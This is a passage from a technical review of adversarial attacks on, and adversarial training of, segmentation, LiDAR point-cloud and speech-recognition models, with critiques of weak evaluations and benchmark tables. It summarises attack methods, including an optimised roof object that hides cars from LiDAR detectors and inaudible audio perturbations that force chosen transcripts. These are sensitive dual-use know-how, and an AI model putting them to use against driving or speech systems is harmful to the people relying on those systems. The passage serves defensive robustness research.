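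There are good reasons to doubt that these networks are robust. Song and colleagues tested them only with PGD and with CW, an older attack that did less damage than PGD in their tests. They report no results under EroSeg, SEA or any ensemble similar to SEA. Doubling the number of PGD steps cut the EroSeg networks' scores by about a quarter to a third, so the shorter attack was still making progress when it stopped. The DDC-AT PSPNet scored almost as well as the EroSeg networks on VOC under 20 steps of PGD, but SEA reduced its score to zero.

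The training objective adds to the doubt because it combines the losses on clean and attacked pictures, and every network that Halmosi and colleagues trained on such a mixture collapsed under strong attacks. The test attacks may also have been unable to use the full budget. Song and colleagues list a parameter α of 0.001 without defining it. If α is the step length, as it usually is, and the tests used the same value, 20 steps can move a pixel by only about 5/255 from its starting value. EroSeg-AT may still give some real robustness, but showing that would require a test like SEA.

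### Segment Anything models

The networks discussed so far choose from a fixed list of classes. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead takes a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outputs a mask of the object the prompt indicates. SAM 2 follows the object through a video, and SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase and finds everything that matches it.

Without a defence, these models are easy to fool. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, computed one perturbation with a budget of 10/255 and added it unchanged to every picture. SAM 3's average mIoU fell from 81.7 to 2.5 on still pictures and from 77.7 to 18.3 on videos. Reusing one perturbation makes this threat more practical than the attacks in SEA, which need a new one for each picture. Corrupting the input and removing small weights from the model gave little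 protection. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, found that blurring, dropping frames and repeatedly giving the model the correct mask did not stop their attack on SAM 3. Neither study tried adversarial training.

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, did train SAM on adversarial examples. They considered training all of its roughly 94 million parameters too expensive and likely to make the model forget what it had learned. Instead they adapted only the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, and only in part. Singular value decomposition writes a layer's weights as a product of three matrices:

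$$W = U P V^{T}$$

U and V describe directions in the layer's input and output, and the diagonal matrix P sets how much each direction contributes. Long and colleagues froze U and V and trained only the entries of P, 512 numbers in all. They trained on VOC pictures attacked at a budget of 16/255, paired with the correct masks.

They tested with attacks aimed at box prompts, at point prompts, and at both. The attack on both is their own cross-prompt attack, which disrupts features that matter for either kind of prompt. The table shows mIoU before and after adaptation, where mIoU measures the overlap between single-object masks. SA-1B is SAM's original training dataset.

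| SAM before → after adaptation | VOC | COCO | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, box prompt | 87.1 → 80.9 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 94.0 → 74.0 |
| Clean, point prompt | 53.5 → 71.3 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 32.0 → 28.7 |
| Attack on box prompts | 16.9 → 39.5 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 |
| Attack on point prompts | 29.5 → 50.8 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 23.7 → 52.2 |
| Cross-prompt attack | 6.4 → 35.0 | 5.9 → 29.6 | 8.1 → 36.0 |

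The improvement carries over to COCO and SA-1B, which weren't used for adaptation. The effect on clean performance depends on the prompt. With box prompts, SAM lost 6 points on VOC and 20 on SA-1B, a large loss for a method meant to preserve its original ability. With point prompts, it gained about 17 points on VOC and COCO. A point on a person's shirt could mean the shirt or the person, and training on VOC masks probably made the model more likely to segment whole objects.

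The scores under attack are hard to interpret because Long and colleagues describe a fixed set of adversarial examples rather than new ones computed as the weights change, and they don't mention rerunning the attacks on the adapted model. If the test images were made to fool the original SAM, the table shows only that those images are less effective against the adapted model. An attacker with access to the adapted weights could compute new examples, and the mIoU might then be much lower.

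Long and colleagues conclude that which parameters are adapted matters more than how many. Adapting nearly all of SAM's parameters gave 8.7 mIoU on VOC under the cross-prompt attack, while LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, gave 27.0. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) found the opposite order for ordinary disturbances such as noise and motion blur. In two medical versions of SAM, full fine-tuning reduced overlap the least, by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and LoRA reduced it the most, by 0.048. A method that handles poor image quality well may therefore do badly against an attacker.

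Some work hardens general-purpose backbones instead. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few trainable inputs to DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, and trains them against attacks on its features. The resulting model still produced fairly good masks on ADE20K under PGD, but the attack maximised cross-entropy, the loss that had made earlier segmentation networks look more robust than they were. A backbone inside a larger system is harder to retrain. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures and keeps its image encoder frozen. Adversarially training that encoder would mean retraining the whole model.

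### Medical images

Medical segmentation has the same problem with small data sets, and its defences often rely on training with a mix of clean and attacked images. *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes adversarial training this way and offers an add-on that changes how the network uses coarse and fine image detail. It reports better results than its baselines on three medical data sets. Given the failures on VOC and Cityscapes, a defence built on such a mix should be tested with long attacks suited to segmentation before anyone relies on it.

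*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) used U-Net, a common design for medical segmentation, to classify computed tomography (CT) images and locate a target in them. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of an optimisation-based attack from nearly 50% to 7% for classification, and to 13% when the training also covered localisation, without harming performance on either task. Both tasks require far fewer decisions per image than segmentation, so the result is weak evidence of how well a U-Net trained this way would outline an organ or tumour under attack.

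## How are point-cloud and LiDAR models adversarially trained?

A point cloud is a list of points, each with three coordinates. A LiDAR scanner on a car produces one by sending out laser pulses in fixed directions and timing their reflections. Each pulse's direction and travel time give the position of one point. The scanner used to record the KITTI driving scenes has 64 beams that sweep a full circle, and it detects most objects within about 120 metres.

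The points in a point cloud are unordered and don't lie on a grid, and a nearby car has far more of them than a distant one. An attacker can therefore move, add or remove points, whereas an attack on an image changes only the values of a fixed set of pixels.

### Which changes could a laser scanner return?

Attacks on point clouds make four kinds of change:

- Shifting moves each point by at most a set distance, much as an attack on a picture changes every pixel slightly.
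- Removing deletes a small share of the points, usually those where the loss has the largest gradient.
- Adding inserts new points near the places where the model is most sensitive.
- Placing an object puts a solid shape in the scene, and the scanner's geometry decides which points it produces.

Only the last of these always produces a scan that a LiDAR sensor could return. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that many point clouds are impossible because the sensor's beams have fixed angles. An error in the measured distance moves a point along its beam, but a sideways shift can put it where no beam goes.

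Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, argue that the other changes are plausible too. Rain and motion distort positions, dark surfaces and fog stop some pulses from returning, and pulses from another car's LiDAR can add false points. But these faults occur more or less at random, while an attacker picks the most damaging combination. An attacker can inject points with a laser, although Tu and colleagues note that such devices are hard to set up and that it is hard to keep the false points consistent while the scanner moves.

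A second scan of the same object can also undo an attack, because the new points fall on different parts of the surface. In *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019), Wen, Lin and colleagues therefore tried to make the surface itself adversarial. They tested this by 3D-printing altered objects and scanning them.

### Classifiers and the first defences

A point-cloud classifier identifies a single object from its points. Xiang, Qi and Li made the first attacks on such models in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018). They shifted or added points, and succeeded every time while keeping the changes within a limit they considered acceptable. Sun, Koenig and colleagues tested two of the defences that followed in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), using ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed objects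 in 40 classes.

The first defence, DUP-Net, deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours and then uses a network to fill in new ones. It kept 84.5% accuracy when the attack targeted only the classifier behind it. The deletion step has no useful gradient, so Sun and colleagues treated it as a fixed mask and passed gradients through the points it kept, which reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The successful attacks moved the points about twice as far as the earlier ones, but people could hardly see the difference.

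The second defence, GvG-PointNet++, uses each part of the object to predict where the object's centre is and discards parts whose prediction is far off. The original tests used only attacks on the classification loss. Sun and colleagues attacked the centre predictions instead, so that the network discarded most of the parts. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, and with a budget of 0.05 per coordinate this attack reduced accuracy from 5.4% to 0.0%. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy was still 17.9%, so Sun and colleagues' claim of complete success applies to the larger budgets.

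### Why pooling affects adversarial training

The points in a point cloud have no order, so a classifier must give the same answer however they are listed. PointNet, the standard design, computes a set of features for each point separately, then combines each feature's values across all points into one number, a step called pooling. Max pooling, the default, keeps only the highest value.

Suppose three points have the values 5, 2 and 1 for some feature. Max pooling outputs 5, and only the first point receives a gradient. With 1,024 points, the other 1,023 contribute nothing to learning that feature. Sum pooling outputs 8 and gives every point the same gradient, which makes training smoother but lets every altered point affect the result. Median pooling outputs 2 and ignores outliers, but it also slows the inner attack, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples.

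Sorting offers more flexibility. FSPool arranges the values of each feature from highest to lowest and learns a weight for each rank. DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues propose, puts the sorted values through a small five-layer network. They trained PointNet with each kind of pooling against seven steps of PGD and tested it at the same budget of 0.05:

| Pooling in PointNet | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 1 step | PGD, 200 steps |
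|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| Max | 80.5% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 44.4% | 25.1% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 61.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 61.4% | 33.6% |

Sorting gave roughly twice the robust accuracy of max pooling without lowering clean accuracy. A normally trained PointNet scored 88.3% in DUP-Net's tests, so adversarial training with DeepSym lowers clean accuracy by about six points. The ranking nearly reverses under FGSM, the one-step attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have put median pooling, the worst design, first and sum pooling last.

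Training with 20 attack steps instead of seven raised DeepSym's robust accuracy substantially, to 47.0%, while max pooling reached only 18.5%. Extra steps bring little benefit on images, and here they helped only when the pooling let the network learn from them. They also more than double the computation needed for training.

DeepSym's scores may still be too high. The seven-step network scored 52.5% against BIM, which resembles PGD without the random start, but nearly 19 points less against PGD, so the result depends heavily on the details of the attack. Three attacks that use no gradients lowered the score less than PGD did, which makes gradient masking less likely, but each had only 2,000 queries per object. Attacks have also improved since then. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) describes one that weights the gradients, adapts its step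 size and works on random parts of the cloud.

### An object on the roof

A LiDAR detector has to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in a whole scan and draw a three-dimensional box around each. Tu and colleagues designed the LiDAR equivalent of an adversarial patch, an object that hides a car from the detector when placed on the car's roof. They chose the roof because people carry furniture and canoes there.

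The object is a mesh, a closed surface made of triangles, with 162 corner points that the attack can move. In each round, the attack works as follows:

- It places the mesh on the roof of a car in a KITTI scan.
- It computes where the scanner's beams would hit the mesh and adds those points to the scan.
- It changes the shape to lower the detector's confidence in every candidate box that overlaps the car, with a penalty that keeps the surface smooth.

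The attack repeats this over many cars and scenes, so one shape works on all of them. Some detectors convert the scan in a way that blocks gradients, so Tu and colleagues attacked these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of 16 shapes and produces new ones by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. On a detector that allowed both methods, the genetic algorithm worked almost as well as gradients.

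An attack succeeds when adding the object makes the detector miss a car it would otherwise detect. The success rate was 77.3% on PIXOR, which uses a grid of the scene from above that records only which cells contain points. It was 57.5% on PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns, and 32.3% on PointRCNN, which works on the raw points. PointRCNN proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car produces more proposals than one object can suppress.

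An unaltered couch on the roof also hid 23.3% of the cars from PIXOR. The couch hid 68.6% after the attack moved its surface by at most 3 centimetres.

Tu and colleagues then retrained PIXOR in two ways. The first put a random mesh on one car in every training scene. The second was a cheap form of adversarial training, which improved the mesh by one step for each update of the detector and started again from a new random mesh every 30 steps. Afterwards they optimised a new mesh against each retrained detector:

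| PIXOR on KITTI | Free shape | Couch | Canoe | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 74.4 |
| Random meshes | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 74.9 |
| Adversarial training | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 74.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate by 66.5 points, but training with random meshes, without any attack, reduced it by 62.9. Much of PIXOR's weakness probably came from a lack of training scenes with anything on a car's roof. That would also explain why the defence barely reduces clean accuracy. The detector only has to learn about one unusual situation, while training against small changes to every point affects the whole scan.

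The result is limited to one detector in simulation, and Tu and colleagues didn't print the object. They suggest that full adversarial training, with a complete attack at each update, might close the remaining gap, but they lacked the computing power to try it.

### Small changes to a whole scan

Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors on KITTI and on the larger Waymo dataset. On KITTI, they shifted points by up to 10 centimetres with 40 steps of PGD, removed 2% of the points, or added 164 points. The detectors kept an average of 47% of their clean mAP after shifting, 62% after removing and 82% after adding. PointPillars was the most vulnerable to shifting, which reduced its mAP from 67.2 to 4.9.

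Detectors that use voxels, small boxes in a three-dimensional grid, seemed much more robust to attacks that shift points. Voxel-RCNN, for example, kept 80% of its mAP. But Zhang and colleagues found that the attack works badly on such detectors, for two reasons. The detector averages the points in each voxel, so they all receive the same gradient and move together. Points can also cross into another voxel, which changes the input in a way the gradient doesn't reflect.

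The attack at first improved one voxel detector, SECOND, which scored 103% of its clean mAP after shifts of up to 7 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues then reversed the direction of the shifts, which did more damage. At 10 centimetres, SECOND kept 71% of its mAP under the reversed attack but only 50% on scans altered to fool PointRCNN. This suggests that SECOND's own gradients were a poor guide for the attack, much as masked gradients are.

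Like DUP-Net, simple input transformations failed once the attack accounted for them. Rotating the scan before detection raised the share of mAP that PointPillars kept under attack from 7% to 60% when the attack did not account for the rotation, but only to 8% when it did.

### Balanced adversarial focal training

Zhang and colleagues also trained the detectors on altered scans. Plain adversarial training lowered clean mAP on most of them, so they developed balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which gives more weight to whichever loss is currently larger, the one on the clean scan or the one on its altered version. It first converts the two losses into shares that add up to one:

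$$p_{clean} = \frac{e^{-L_{clean}}}{e^{-L_{clean}} + e^{-L_{adv}}}, \qquad p_{adv} = 1 - p_{clean}$$

The scan with the lower loss has the higher share. BAFT then computes a weight for each loss, and divides both weights by their sum:

$$\tilde{w} = -(1-p)^{2}\,\ln p + 0.5$$

If the loss is 1 on the clean scan and 2 on the altered one, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 and 0.70. The detector therefore learns mostly from the altered scan until the losses are closer together. The constant 0.5 keeps either weight from approaching zero.

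The inner attack takes only one step, with a budget of 5 centimetres for shifts. The table gives mAP on KITTI for clean scans and for scans with shifts of up to 10 centimetres:

| Detector | Input format | Normal training | Plain adversarial training | BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 69.6 / 49.3 | 65.6 / 85.0 | 70.4 / 77.3 |
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 74.4 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 69.7 | 76.6 / 78.4 |
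| PDV | voxels | 75.9 / 46.8 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| Part-A² | voxels | 74.9 / 56.2 | 72.7 / 83.3 | 74.1 / 82.1 |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 71.0 / 35.4 | 73.3 / 60.5 | 75.2 / 67.5 |
| PointPillars | columns | 67.2 / 4.9 | 64.7 / 47.2 | 65.2 / 44.9 |
| 3DSSD | points | 71.5 / 13.6 | 69.9 / 34.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | points | 72.6 / 10.5 | 70.9 / 38.4 | 72.3 / 35.2 |

BAFT does better on clean scans. Its average there is 72.4, compared with 70.3 for plain adversarial training and 72.1 for normal training.

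The scores under attack are less trustworthy. After plain adversarial training, three of the four voxel detectors score higher on attacked scans than on clean ones, and after BAFT all four do. SECOND, for instance, scores 65.6 mAP on clean scans and 85.0 under attack. The attack fails in these cases because it makes objects easier to detect. One possible cause is the reversed direction, which happened to harm the undefended detectors but may help the retrained ones. The attack also computes its changes from the true boxes, so a detector trained on the altered points could learn to infer the boxes from those changes.

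The results in the last three rows are more believable, because the attack worked well on those detectors before training. Both methods raise their mAP under attack by 18 to 42 points. BAFT scores 2 to 3 points lower than plain adversarial training under attack but 0.5 to 1.4 points higher on clean scans. Even these gains under attack may be overstated, since Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the test attacks for the retrained detectors. BAFT also trains on a mixture of clean and altered scans, and segmentation networks trained on such mixtures collapsed under stronger attacks.

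Adversarial training helped less against the other two attacks. With 2% of the points removed, plain adversarial training raised PointRCNN's mAP from 49.7 to 52.7, and BAFT raised it to 53.8. Training on added points harmed both detectors that work on raw points. Plain adversarial training lowered PointRCNN's mAP from 72.6 to 36.9 on clean scans and from 56.8 to 30.4 under attack. BAFT lowered them less, to 63.1 and 54.5.

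### INTACT and sensor noise

The term adversarial training also appears in work on faulty sensors. *INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trains a teacher network to identify the points that matter most to its predictions. A student network then trains on scans in which many of those points are missing or displaced, and the disturbances grow stronger over time.

Darabi and colleagues tested the result only on scans that had lost half of their points or contained random noise. For cars in KITTI, PointPillars scores 77.3 mAP on clean scans. With normal training, this falls to 56.1 with missing points and 50.9 with noise. With INTACT, the corresponding scores are 75.8 and 73.0. These are large gains against sensor faults, but they don't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who chooses the changes. Some of the reporting is also careless, as the abstract gives tracking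 improvements of 9.6% and 12.4%, but the scores it lists rise by 11.0 and 21.2 points.

Tu and colleagues' PIXOR is the only adversarially trained LiDAR detector described here that was clearly tested against an attack rebuilt for the retrained model. Zhang and colleagues designed adaptive attacks, but only against input transformations such as rotation.

### Are newer detectors more robust?

Better architectures have not solved the problem. In July 2026, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent detectors with two older ones on Waymo and nuScenes, another collection of driving scenes. They used five attacks designed for LiDAR and concluded that the recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors. The table shows how much of its average precision for cars each detector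 lost:

| Detector | Input format | Shifting, nuScenes | Adding, nuScenes | Removing, nuScenes | Shifting, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | columns | 10% | 85% | 26% | 9% |
| PillarNeSt (recent) | columns | 20% | 32% | 25% | 19% |
| CenterPoint (older) | voxels | 66% | 4% | 15% | 91% |
| FocalFormer3D (recent) | voxels | 39% | 8% | 21% | 89% |

A detector's vulnerability depends more on its input format than on the age of its design. Voxel detectors are most vulnerable to shifted points, and column-based detectors to added ones. Detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists was often harder to protect than detection of cars. FocalFormer3D lost 82% of its average precision on those three groups when the attack shifted points in nuScenes.

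Zhang and colleagues measured nearly the opposite. In their tests, shifting points almost disabled PointPillars but affected voxel detectors much less. The data and budgets differ, but the most likely reason for the disagreement is that each attack works better on some input formats than others. A detector may therefore score well under one attack only because that attack is a poor match for it.

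Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors resist black-box attacks also calls for caution, because they tried only one such attack, LiDAttack, which typically lowered average precision by less than 2.6%. The genetic algorithm of Tu and colleagues also worked without gradients, and its roof object hid more than three quarters of the cars from PIXOR.

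## Can speech recognisers be made robust by adversarial training?

An automatic speech recogniser turns a recording into text. Researchers have trained recognisers on adversarial examples since at least 2018. They often used single-step attacks, and few tested the trained model against an attacker who knew it.

A speech recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, that record the sound wave's amplitude. Most recognisers cut the recording into short overlapping frames and measure each frame's energy in a range of frequency bands. A neural network then converts these measurements into text in one of two main ways.

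Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assigns a probability to every letter and to a "blank" symbol at each frame. The recogniser merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so the frames c, c, blank, a, t, t become "cat". An attention-based recogniser has an encoder, which summarises the recording, and a decoder, which writes the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token the decoder chooses depends on those it has already written, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. Hybrid recognisers combine the scores of both methods.

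The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = 100 \cdot \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the true transcript. Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen lights off" and the recogniser writes "turn the chicken lights off now". It deleted "please", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and inserted "now". Three errors in six words give a WER of 50%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%.

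### Any wrong transcript, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, so it raises the loss on the true transcript. A targeted attack has to produce a sentence the attacker chose, so it lowers the loss on that sentence. The targeted attack is much harder. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, needed about two minutes per recording for an untargeted attack on a medium-sized recogniser and about 25 minutes for a targeted one.

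A defence can therefore stop one kind of attack and fail against the other. Evaluators check for both by comparing the output with the true transcript and with the attacker's sentence. A high WER against the attacker's sentence means that the targeted attack failed, but the recogniser's transcript may still be wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks matter more. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, considered untargeted attacks less interesting because they often cause only spelling errors. Olivier and Raj pointed out that someone could use an untargeted attack to get hateful speech past an automatic filter, because any wrong transcript would do.

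### What may an attacker add to a recording?

The audio version of the pixel budget limits the change to each sample of the waveform, on a scale from −1 to 1. Another common limit is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the whole recording x with the whole perturbation δ:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

At 40 decibels (dB) the speech has 100 times the amplitude of the perturbation, and at 0 dB they are equally strong.

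Neither a per-sample limit nor an SNR limit matches human hearing well. Suppose a vowel reaches an amplitude of 0.5 and the pause after it has a background hiss of 0.001. A perturbation of 0.005 per sample is a hundredth of the vowel's amplitude but five times the hiss, so a listener will probably hear it in the pause. An SNR limit doesn't prevent this, because it averages over the recording and so lets the attacker put all the noise in one place.

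A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. Qin and colleagues used a model of this effect to calculate how much energy could be hidden at each frequency from moment to moment, and penalised any part of the perturbation above that threshold. In the final stage of their attack, they did not limit how much each audio sample could change. All 1,000 of their targeted attacks on Lingvo, an attention-based recogniser, succeeded.

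In an online test, listeners reported background noise in 19% of the clean recordings, 23% of the masked attacks and 66% of attacks made with an older method that limits the change to each audio sample. When they heard a clean recording and a masked attack side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Attacks are also harder to carry out through a loudspeaker, because echoes change the sound before it reaches the microphone. The masked attacks never worked in simulated rooms. Qin and colleagues then optimised attacks over many random rooms. More than 60% of these succeeded in rooms not used in the optimisation, but every listener heard noise. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard something. None of these attacks worked fully through a real loudspeaker.

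Adversarial training nearly always uses the per-sample limit. This limit takes little compute to enforce, since projection only has to clip each sample, whereas checking a masking threshold means analysing the frequencies at every step. There is no particular reason to expect a recogniser trained this way to resist a perturbation that is large but inaudible.

### Single-step training

In the first of these studies, *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) wanted a recogniser that copes better with ordinary noise rather than attacks. They updated the network on each batch of recordings, then altered the batch with one FGSM step and updated the network again on the result. The attack changed the frequency features rather than the waveform, so its budget of 0.3 per value isn't comparable with a waveform budget.

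They also tried teacher-student training, which needs the same speech in a clean and a noisy version. A teacher network learns from the clean version, and a student network hears the noisy one and learns to match both the correct labels and the teacher's output. The table gives the WER on Aurora-4, a collection of read newspaper text:

| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Both | Average |
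|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| FGSM examples | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher-student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher-student, FGSM examples | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |
| Teacher-student, random changes | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |

Random changes of the same size helped much less than FGSM, so the benefit depends on the direction of the gradient and not just on having more data. The gain was largest on the hardest recordings, while recognition of clean speech got slightly worse. On CHiME-4, which has real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, training on FGSM examples lowered the WER from 30.55% to 28.82%. Sun and colleagues never attacked the trained networks, so the study is evidence about robustness to noise, not to adversarial attacks.

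Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, did test their recogniser under attack. They noticed that adding up the loss over a whole sentence can blur a perturbation that would have worked on a few words. Their attack instead computes a gradient for each short stretch of the transcript, scales these gradients to the same size, adds them up and takes a single step. In training, they attacked each batch with a probability of 5%, and only in the last five of ten epochs.

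On TEDlium, a collection of recorded talks, the baseline recogniser had a WER of 18.6% on clean speech and 89.9% under attack. The best adversarially trained network had WERs of 16.9% and 56.8%. Part of both improvements may come from the network's design rather than from adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on clean speech. The baseline was a ready-made model with 50 million parameters, while the adversarially trained networks had a different design with 14 million, and Kürzinger and colleagues didn't train the smaller design without adversarial examples.

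The test was also weak. It used the same single-step attack as the training, and networks trained on FGSM images had often lost all their robustness when an attack took several steps. It also changed the features rather than the audio. Feature extraction discards information, so an attacker can't turn altered features back into sound exactly, and some may match no possible recording. Even on this weak test, the trained network got more than half of the words wrong.

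### Random noise, vocoders and denoisers

Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, decided against adversarial training. They argued that it needs careful tuning and can fail against attacks not used in training. Instead, they trained the recogniser on recordings with random Gaussian noise added. They also tried putting a vocoder in front of the recogniser. A vocoder is a network that rebuilds a waveform from a compressed description of the sound, and this rebuilding should remove the adversarial perturbation.

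They tested DeepSpeech 2, which uses CTC, and Espresso, which uses attention. Their attacks were FGSM, seven steps of PGD, and the masked attack of Qin and colleagues. The PGD column uses a limit of 0.01 per sample. In the last column, a low WER means that the attacker got the chosen sentence:

| WER | Clean | PGD, 7 steps | Masked attack, true transcript | Masked attack, attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
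| DeepSpeech 2 | 10.9% | 97.5% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| With noise training | 13.2% | 87.5% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
| With noise training and vocoder | 17.0% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| Same, attacker knows the vocoder | 17.5% | 76.7% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso | 4.4% | 22.6% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| With noise training | 5.6% | 18.1% | 99.7% | 12.6% |
| With noise training and vocoder | 5.2% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

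Noise training alone did little against untargeted attacks. The vocoder seemed to do much better until the attacker could compute gradients through it. It still kept the attacker from getting a chosen sentence transcribed, which Żelasko and colleagues rightly count as a success, but DeepSpeech's transcripts were almost entirely wrong again. Żelasko and colleagues didn't run this test on Espresso, whose figures with the vocoder look best, because it would have taken too much computation.

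Espresso's own robustness to PGD is doubtful as well. A single FGSM step with the same limit raised its WER to 65.3%, nearly three times its WER under seven-step PGD. More steps should do at least as much damage, so the PGD attack was probably a poor one.

Many of the same researchers later turned to adversarial training. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) put a denoiser in front of a Conformer recogniser, which combines convolution and attention. A denoiser trained on premade adversarial examples failed once the attacker took the denoiser into account. The best defence connected the two networks and adversarially trained the denoiser while keeping the recogniser frozen. Against 500 steps of PGD, this lowered the WER measured against the true transcript by an average of 45 points and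 raised the WER measured against the attacker's target sentence by 68.

This is better evidence than the earlier single-step results because the attack ran for many steps. The first denoiser's failure is consistent with the results for object detectors, where training on a fixed set of patches gave little protection against new ones.

### Does ordinary noise training already help?

Developers already often train commercial and academic recognisers on recordings with added noise. If this also protected the recognisers from attacks, developers could avoid the extra computation that adversarial training requires. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained each of four recognisers in three ways: on unaltered recordings, on speech slightly sped up or slowed down, and on speech with speed changes, background noise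 and echoes together. They then attacked each trained version with a targeted attack of up to 3,000 steps.

The table compares the first and last kinds of training. The final column gives the level of the perturbation below the speech, so a smaller number means that the attacker had to add louder noise:

| Recogniser | WER in noise | Attack success | Perturbation below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB |
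| Attention model, 5,000 tokens | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB |
| Attention model, 1,000 tokens | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB |

Noise training improved adversarial robustness in only some of the models that Pizzi and colleagues tested, although they conclude that it helps across the board. The two attention models that learned mostly from scratch became somewhat harder to fool, but an attacker still succeeded at least 74% of the time. Fooling the second attention model took a perturbation four decibels louder, or about 1.6 times as high at its peak. The wav2vec model, which had already learned from a great deal of speech, gained nothing from the full mixture of noise, echoes and speed changes. Oddly, when that model was trained with speed changes alone, the attacker had to make the perturbation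 almost 6 dB louder, but adding noise and echoes removed this benefit.

### Whisper and the limits of more data

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, tested the same idea on a far larger scale. It learned from about 681,000 hours of varied speech and copes very well with background noise. Olivier and Raj attacked all its sizes with 200 steps of PGD on 75 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. They compared the results with a transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained on LibriSpeech alone:

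| Recogniser | Parameters | Clean | Random noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

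An adversarial perturbation with a hundredth of the speech's amplitude reduced the largest model's accuracy slightly more than random noise as strong as the speech. Whisper small's extra training data made it much more robust to random noise than the SpeechBrain model, but no more robust to attack. Larger models were more robust to both, but still far from robust enough.

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found the same gap when they limited the change to each sample. At a limit of 0.005, Whisper base had a WER of 5.5% with random noise, compared with 5.3% on clean audio, while 100 steps of PGD raised it to 76.8%.

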